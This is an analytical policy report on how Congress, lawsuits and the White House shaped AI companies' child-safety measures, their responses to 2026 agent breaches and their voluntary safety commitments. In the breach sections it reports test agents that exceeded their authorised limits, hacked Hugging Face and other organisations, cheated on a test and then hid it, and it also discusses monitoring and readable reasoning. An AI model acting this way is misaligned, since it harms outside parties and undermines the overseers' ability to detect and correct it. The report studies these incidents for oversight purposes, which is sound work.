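| Meta's limits on topics and characters | August 29 | Good on romance; Hawley mainly wanted documents | Earlier guidelines inadequate | Leak to Reuters |
| OpenAI's parental controls | August 26 | Met Raine's minimum | "Heartbreaking cases"; work already underway | Raine lawsuit |
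| OpenAI's age prediction and teen rules | September 16 | Good, but published before the testimony | Advice from experts | Unclear; the hearing explains the date |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | October 29 | Very close | News reports and regulators' questions | Several, including lawsuits and Congress |

The lawsuits may have motivated the companies to act, with the hearing serving as a deadline. A lawsuit can run for years without a specific day when a company needs something to announce, whereas a hearing has a fixed date, with cameras and sympathetic witnesses. OpenAI's behavior on September 16 fits this interpretation very well.

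The hearing explains the rest of OpenAI's schedule less well. On September 2 the company had set its own deadline for parental controls, which it met on September 29. Altman gave no delivery date for age prediction on September 16, and two weeks later the company still planned to build it "over the coming months". The hearing probably prompted OpenAI to announce a plan on a particular day, but not to finish carrying it out.

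Others think legal liability explains everything, and the two senators who led the hearing came close to saying so. Dick Durbin, a former trial lawyer, told the parents that "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change". Hawley said the companies would not change until they had to face a jury. Neither suggested a hearing would be enough, though they were not neutral, since both were promoting bills to make it easier for victims to sue.

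Character.AI's history supports them. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued it in October 2024. OpenAI also responded on the day of the Raine lawsuit. The legal threat to Character.AI then grew. Garcia testified that the judge in her case had so far rejected the company's claim that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, and IAPP reported that another family sued on the day of the hearing.

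But Garcia's lawsuit had been going for a year before Character.AI banned open-ended chat in October 2025, so that case alone can't explain the timing. Liability also explains Meta's August changes poorly, because they followed a leak rather than a lawsuit. Meta may have feared future lawsuits, but companies nearly always have some reason to fear being sued, so this explanation would fit almost any change and be very hard to disprove.

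The lawsuits and the hearing also reinforced each other. The parents could describe their children's conversations in detail partly because they and their lawyers had collected them, and the hearing brought their cases to a national audience. If that attention added to the pressure on Character.AI, Congress contributed to the ban even if the company was mainly worried about the courts. My best guess is that Congress did contribute, but the lawsuits mattered more.

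### The GUARD Act

The hearing's influence is easier to see in legislation. Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, six weeks after he chaired it. According to Medill (2026), The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* and Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would:

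- require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages;
- ban AI companions for minors;
- require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials;
- create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others.

The first two provisions are what Torney asked for at the hearing, and the third covers two of Prinstein's requests. Hawley may have had some of these ideas already, but the parents remained part of his case for the bill. They watched the Judiciary Committee approve it unanimously on April 30, 2026, and K-12 Dive reported that Hawley spoke about Setzer's death during the session. Blumenthal had hoped in 2023 that AI companies would act voluntarily, but he now said, "I'm done with 'trust us'" (Senator Blumenthal's office).

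The committee's vote cleared the bill for consideration by the full Senate, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it as of early December 2026, so its requirements are not yet binding.

Civil liberties groups consider the bill's language too broad. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media bills, where they were ineffective. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, so that children can still use helpful tools. The parents' testimony is a reason to doubt that parental controls are enough. Doe had used them along with screen-time limits, but her son got past them.

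Other bills on chatbots and children compete with the GUARD Act. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026 (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed another bill in July that would require safeguards for parents and prohibit romantic conversations with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). The House passed a package of child safety bills on June 29, which several senators called "toothless". On August 5 a Senate committee approved four proposals, some of them about chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Nearly everyone in Congress seems to want to protect children from chatbots, but the House and Senate have not agreed on how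 to do it.

### How well the new protections work

The earliest evidence was discouraging. Torney testified that the night before the hearing, Meta AI was still giving his researchers dangerous material about self-harm and eating disorders, more than two weeks after Meta announced that it would stop. Meta had said it was still introducing the changes, so they may not have been fully in place.

OpenAI's parental controls protect only families that use them. A teenager has to accept the parent's invitation and can later unlink the account, though OpenAI notifies the parent. OpenAI warned that the safeguards were "not foolproof". Its later *An update on our mental health-related work* reported "encouraging engagement from families", but engagement does not show whether the controls prevent harm.

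In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and it now automatically places users there if it estimates that they are under 18, so a parent doesn't have to act. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and that the product will consistently identify itself as AI. Prinstein had asked for reminders that the chatbot is AI eleven months earlier. OpenAI has also begun publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive conversations with minors. These tests are more useful than a general assurance, but OpenAI chooses and runs them itself.

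Character.AI's ban can work only if the company can tell which users are under 18. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" but said Character.AI had not explained how its age checks would work. She also worried about teenagers suddenly losing a character they had become emotionally dependent on. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force since November 25, 2025, but the listing does not show how many teenagers get around it.

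Outsiders could answer some of these questions with the method Common Sense Media used, in which researchers posed as 14-year-olds and recorded what Meta AI told them. By repeating the same conversations, including long ones, on all three services every few months, they could see whether the safeguards were improving and whether a teenager could get around them by claiming to be an adult.

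## The agent breaches of 2026, the investigations and the White House accord

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own test models had entered three other organizations' systems. In August Meta became the third major developer to report such a breach, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

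Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI within ten days of its disclosure, and a Senate investigation followed in September. Meanwhile, the White House was dealing with the same companies and got six of them to sign a safety accord the day before the Senate's hearing on the breaches.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI and Anthropic brief House committee staff in private |
| June 2 | Trump orders a voluntary review process for new models |
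| July 21 | OpenAI acknowledges that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 31 | Two House members ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| August 4 | The White House shows companies its review framework |
| August 10 | House Democrats write to OpenAI, Anthropic and the Speaker |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report on the breach |
| September 8 | A departing Anthropic researcher criticizes the company and OpenAI |
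| September 10 | Hawley's investigation becomes public |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| September 30 | The Senate holds the "Rogue AI" hearing |
| October 15 | A White House task force adopts its charter |
| December 3 | The task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines |

### What Congress and the White House were doing before July

In April OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on new models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was withholding its model, Mythos Preview, from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week. After an earlier briefing on how people get around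 chatbots' safeguards, Representative Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

These briefings, like the hearing Ogles's subcommittee held in early June, were mainly about what people might do with AI. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) describes that hearing as an examination of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. In July, however, the companies had to explain models that had attacked outsiders without being told to.

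President Trump had meanwhile signed an executive order on June 2 that gave officials 60 days to design a review process for the most powerful models. Developers could submit a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

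But that same month the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. In 2023 Altman had asked Congress to create an agency that could stop a model's release. Congress never did, but the executive branch found a way to stop a release under existing law. From then on, the companies had a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with the White House than to fear a letter from a member of Congress.

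### A rulebook that nobody outside could read

On August 4 officials showed a draft of the review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The officials did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Some of the contents leaked. According to Nolan, the framework covers models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. It appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

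The framework would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, but the model mainly responsible for the July breach was a research model for internal use, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A review before release can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

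Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements two years earlier, wanted a civilian agency to run the reviews publicly. Her complaint matters for oversight generally, because a committee will struggle to question a company about its compliance with rules that the committee's witnesses have never seen.

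### The House asks questions

Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, sent the first letter on July 31. Their letter, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), asked OpenAI for a briefing and gave no deadline. They were concerned that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not noticed in time. That week Altman was also due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026). There is no public transcript because this was a meeting, not testimony.

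House Democrats were much more specific on August 10. Twenty-nine of them wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*. The letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), has 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, and asks for answers within two weeks. Among other things, the members wanted to know:

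- whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of such an incident;
- how often in the past year its agents had gone beyond their authorized limits, and how many of these cases it had disclosed;
- whether OpenAI monitored the system on which it tested its models;
- what OpenAI was doing to comply with its own safety framework.

With the letter's last question, the members accused OpenAI of releasing a model in February that it rated as high risk for hacking, without certain safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act independently for long periods, but the members pointed out that the company had also admitted it lacked robust tests for that ability. The members were using a voluntary commitment much as a regulator would use a rule, by quoting the company's own text and asking for proof of compliance, although they could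 not punish a bad answer.

Nineteen Democrats also signed the letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the companies' chief executives. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for independent experts to testify too, and complained that Anthropic had taken months to detect its models' attacks. The House does not appear to have held such a hearing by early December.

Other members of Congress were already proposing remedies. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) revived the idea of a kill switch, which Stuart Russell had put to the Senate in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause the development of new models.

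### What OpenAI disclosed and changed

OpenAI answered only some of the House Democrats' questions, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply.

OpenAI's most informative response was a public report on August 26, two days after the Democrats' deadline. It gave a detailed timeline, the first thing they had asked for. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the company did not understand what this meant and resumed its security tests in July. The agents had started posting on an unauthorized message board on May 12, but OpenAI's security staff did not notice unusual activity until July 19.

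The letter may have influenced what went into the report, but a few days before the Democrats wrote, OpenAI's researchers had already told a security conference in Las Vegas how the agents coordinated. Important evidence on the question about warnings came from the New York Times, which reported on September 29, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about security months before the breach.

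OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its frontier models until it had improved security. It promised to monitor its models' written reasoning throughout advanced training and use.

Congress probably did not cause the pause. Altman said in a podcast published on July 28, three days before the first letter, that OpenAI had "paused training". The House Democrats quoted this remark and asked which models he meant. OpenAI's promise of more monitoring did come after their letter, and it matches their questions about unmonitored tests. But this is weak evidence that Congress prompted the promise. OpenAI had just failed to notice its own agents attacking another company, so better monitoring was an obvious remedy even without a suggestion from 29 members of Congress.

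The dates are weaker evidence of what prompted a later decision. On September 28, two days before the hearing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said on television that the company was pacing its progress so that it could make "very confident safety cases". By then Hawley was investigating, the White House had invited the company's president to lunch, and OpenAI may simply have found a problem with the model. The date alone cannot show which of these mattered, though the company's test results might.

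### Hawley opens an investigation

OpenAI's own report on the breach led to more questioning from Senator Josh Hawley, who wrote to Altman on September 9 that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted him to investigate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone astray. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details.

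Hawley asked 16 questions and demanded a wide range of documents, including OpenAI's internal policies, by October 1. There was some need for this because an outside inquiry into the incident by METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had been incomplete and limited in scope.

On the day Hawley's letter became public, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. According to ABC News, OpenAI's spokesman answered both senators by pointing to the report the company had already published. There is no public sign that OpenAI has since answered Hawley's questions in writing.

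Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had announced that week that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. In his letter, Hawley mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The senators were reacting partly to AI companies' own employees, as they had in 2024. The companies might also have been responding to these employees in anything they did later in September, and Congress might not have made much difference.

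### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley held his hearing on September 30, a day before OpenAI's answers were due. Altman had declined to come, and the senators questioned five outsiders, probably without the documents Hawley had demanded.

Chris Painter of METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in one security test, and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. He said the agents had been cheating on the test and had then spent days trying to hide it. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody in government knew how many such incidents had occurred, because companies might never report them.

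According to Liu, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and an effort to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off unreadable reasoning was, Hobbhahn said, "Minus 12 months." He added that researchers had no reliable way to deal with it.

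Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, urged the senators to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove that the company was careless. This would help because criminal hacking laws usually depend on a person's intent, and no person intended the attack on Hugging Face. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial equipment, asked for better information sharing about attacks and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack. Daniel Kokotajlo warned that companies might soon put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision.

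Hawley also favored liability. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same standards as makers of other products, which he put in lay terms as "if you break it, you pay for it".

Other senators were more worried about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, did not expect China to pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, saw a similar dilemma. Altman had used the same argument about a national race to oppose strict regulation in 2025, but now Gallego challenged it, doubting that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate freely.

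### Why OpenAI did not face a subpoena

Congress does not appear to have subpoenaed either OpenAI or Anthropic by early December. The House Democrats who wanted sworn testimony had no power to issue subpoenas. Hawley was in a stronger position, but he would probably have needed someone else's agreement, because his disaster management subcommittee is not one of the two Senate panels whose chairs can issue subpoenas without the other party's consent.

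He might well have got it, since Kim shared his concern about unreported incidents. But when the hearing opened, OpenAI had not yet missed the deadline for his questions, so it was a poor moment to escalate. After that, members of Congress had an election to fight, and the accord gave Republican leaders a reason to let the White House handle the matter.

### The accord of September 29

The accord's official title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign the accord.

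Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems. Each also promised to work with an independent external auditor to check whether the controls are effective, and to have a board committee review the internal and external auditors' reports.

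Trump called these promises "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking any of them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that, according to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". They also noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. OpenAI, for example, had provided for outside audits in its first safety framework in 2023 and given a board committee power over releases in 2024, but neither measure prevented the breach.

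Some officials think the accord has more force than it seems to. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the administration's AI task force, believes that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). His reasoning is presumably that once an auditor has told directors in writing that the controls are failing, the company cannot assure investors that they work without risking a fraud case. This could be a deterrent, especially for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so it would do little for a company like Hugging Face, whose complaint is that someone else's agents broke in.

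### How much credit Congress deserves

The companies signed the accord a day before the hearing, so the testimony could not have influenced it, but they may have acted in anticipation of the hearing. OpenAI, at least, knew the hearing was coming, since Hawley had invited Altman. OpenAI had also announced its new board committee a day before the 2024 hearing, and its plans for age prediction on the morning of the 2025 hearing on chatbots. This looks like a habit, but in 2026 the White House had its own reason for the date, because it was holding a daylong event to celebrate AI that included the launch of a government chatbot.

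The accord did come after the letters and Hawley's investigation, so it's worth comparing its content with what members had asked for.

| Request | Who made it | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Sponsors of a bill pending in August | Included, but each company hires its own auditor |
| Better monitoring of agents | Implied by House Democrats' questions | Included |
| Release of the logs | House Democrats | Missing |
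| Federal agencies' access to safety information | Van Hollen | Missing |
| Reports of other incidents | House Democrats; later Kim | Missing |
| Liability for damage | Hawley | Missing |

The companies agreed to measures they would control themselves and left out any that would have given outsiders information or a claim for money. The promise about hacking clearly responds to the breaches, but anyone drafting an accord that September would have included it even if Congress had sent no letters.

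The White House is the strongest rival explanation for the accord. It had been negotiating with these companies over model reviews since June and hosted the signing. Curi reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had been privately encouraging some oversight. David Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, were wary of new regulation. The accord includes audits but no penalties, which is roughly what one would expect from a compromise between these two camps.

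Public opinion also explains the timing well. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections on November 3 were five weeks away, so Trump had plenty of reason to be seen acting on AI. Republicans also faced anger in many communities over new data centers, and Trump used the same event to promise that tech companies would make "massive contributions" to those communities.

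The companies also had legal and financial worries. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the breach on the day of the accord, but the agreement was ready to sign by then, so the lawsuit does not explain it.

None of the participants credited Congress. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". These accounts are self-serving, but little in the circumstances contradicts them. The usual way for Congress to influence a voluntary commitment is to make a law look likely, and in September 2026 that threat was weak. Trump had said in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", and opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on the day of the signing.

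Congress probably contributed a little to the accord by keeping the breaches in the news. The accord may have had a larger effect on Congress. Speaker Johnson, who controlled whether the House would hold the hearings Casar wanted, did not want to call the executives to testify, and the agreement they had just signed with the president gave him a convenient alternative. He stood with Trump and the executives after the signing and told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI.

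### What has happened since

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report and fix any such behavior at once (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This comes close to the reporting that Kim had found lacking two weeks earlier, but the visa incident explains the directive much better than his remarks do.

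The task force adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would help run a working group on the accord. Michael, one of the officials wary of regulation, would build the system for companies to report hacks and other problems. The leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

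The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, and that by January 31, 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

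The commitment on the board committee is less firm: each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All the commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

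## Audits of whether the promises were kept

The audits promised in the September 2026 accord have not happened yet, but since 2025 several outside groups have scored AI companies on the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks. If companies routinely break such promises, a hearing that produces another one achieves little.

### Eight promises as thirty yes-or-no questions

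The most detailed audit of the White House commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies: the fifteen that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They worked as follows:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the official wording. A commitment has between two and seven indicators.
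2. For each company, they gathered documents that the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies. They used an AI search tool to find more, and ignored leaks and news reports.
3. Two researchers separately judged every company on every indicator, 480 judgments in all. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.
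4. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76 percent. The whole team discussed the others and settled on a score.

Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that would involve.

A company's final score is the share of the 30 indicators that it met. The table shows how OpenAI got the highest one.

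| Commitment | Indicators | Met by OpenAI | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 3 | 3 | |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | Program to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 2 | |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 5 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 3 | Giving power to trust and safety teams |
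| Help with major social problems | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

OpenAI met 25 of 30 indicators (83 percent). Every indicator counts equally, so the promise to publish reports counts more than twice as much toward the score as the promise to protect model weights.

The average score was 53 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four indicators out of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45.

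The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their detailed results. The figures differ because the detailed results credit Palantir with all three security indicators by default, since it does not appear to build frontier models.

Default credits also raised other scores. Anthropic got all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it made no models that produce either. Excluding those four indicators, it met 20 of 26, or 77 percent.

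### How to read a zero, and a high score

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights very well and still score zero because it hadn't disclosed how, and it might have good reason not to, since describing its defenses could help an attacker.

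OpenAI scored zero for insider threats, although Altman had said in his written Senate testimony in 2023 that the company had controls against them. Those controls may not have amounted to a detection program, or OpenAI may have had one and not described it. The study cannot show which is true. For the commitment to public reporting, however, not disclosing information is itself a failure, because the companies had promised to publish it.

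A point awarded to a company can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with limiting access to its model weights because the company had described a system for doing so. The score does not reflect William Saunders's Senate testimony about weak security at OpenAI, because the study relies only on companies' own documents.

The researchers also gave a company credit for a useful step even if its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

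Even an accurate high score would not show that a company acted because of its commitment. OpenAI had arranged outside testing of GPT-4 before the White House asked for a promise. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers scored higher because the commitments already suited the way they did business.

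A better test of whether the White House commitments caused companies to improve would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, and to companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. Suppose OpenAI had met 18 indicators in June 2023 and 25 at the end of 2024. If the companies that never signed had also gained about seven, the commitments would explain little of OpenAI's improvement.

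### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul were supposed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment.

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including some that had joined the commitments after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six others that had promised a framework and published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026. The missing frameworks are the clearest failures in any of the audits,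 because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Scores on each criterion range from 0 to 100 percent, and a firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

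Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework.

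These scores measure how much a company promised on paper, so a company that made detailed promises and ignored them would outscore one that promised very little and did all of it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from safety testing to whistleblower protection. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

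The table compares the three sets of results for some of the best-known companies.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
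| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83 percent and 33 percent are compatible because they measure different things. The company received 83 percent for doing much of what a fairly undemanding text required, and 33 percent for a document that falls well short of aviation standards.

Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, and the cutoff for a C+ is 2.3. The institute also added two indicators and a panelist between the two editions.

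Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI and that several panelists share its concerns. One of those panelists is Stuart Russell, who testified to the Senate in 2023. Mistral objected that the index unfairly penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

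None of these groups could examine a company's internal information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because there are no standard external audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to companies' unpublished information. An auditor with that access could find out, for instance, whether OpenAI had a program to detect insider threats.

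### Promises that companies weakened

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Among the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the 75 percent figure to just under half.

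Companies often failed to point out what they had changed. Where a company published some account of its revision, the account did not show both what had changed and in which direction for 64 percent of the changes. The accounts mentioned about half of these changes only in general terms. For example, Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI development, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

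These percentages depend on many fine judgments. A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, although Anthropic's framework was one of those under study. No person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. But Zhu prints the old and new wording of the most important changes, so readers can judge those.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind. It narrowed that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, and now promises to delay only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model. Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable".

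Under the new wording, the promise lapses when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The change has a reasonable argument behind it, since if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, leaving nobody safer. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

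**OpenAI's promise of outside access.** In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second version, from April 2025, keeps only an optional clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI's published list of twelve changes omits this one, and Zhu found no explanation for it.

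OpenAI was more open about another change. It announced that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections.

The dropped sentence about government access is especially relevant to Congress because five senators had asked OpenAI for such access in 2024. The company told Senator Schatz in 2025 that its work with the government was continuing, but without the promise it has more freedom to stop.

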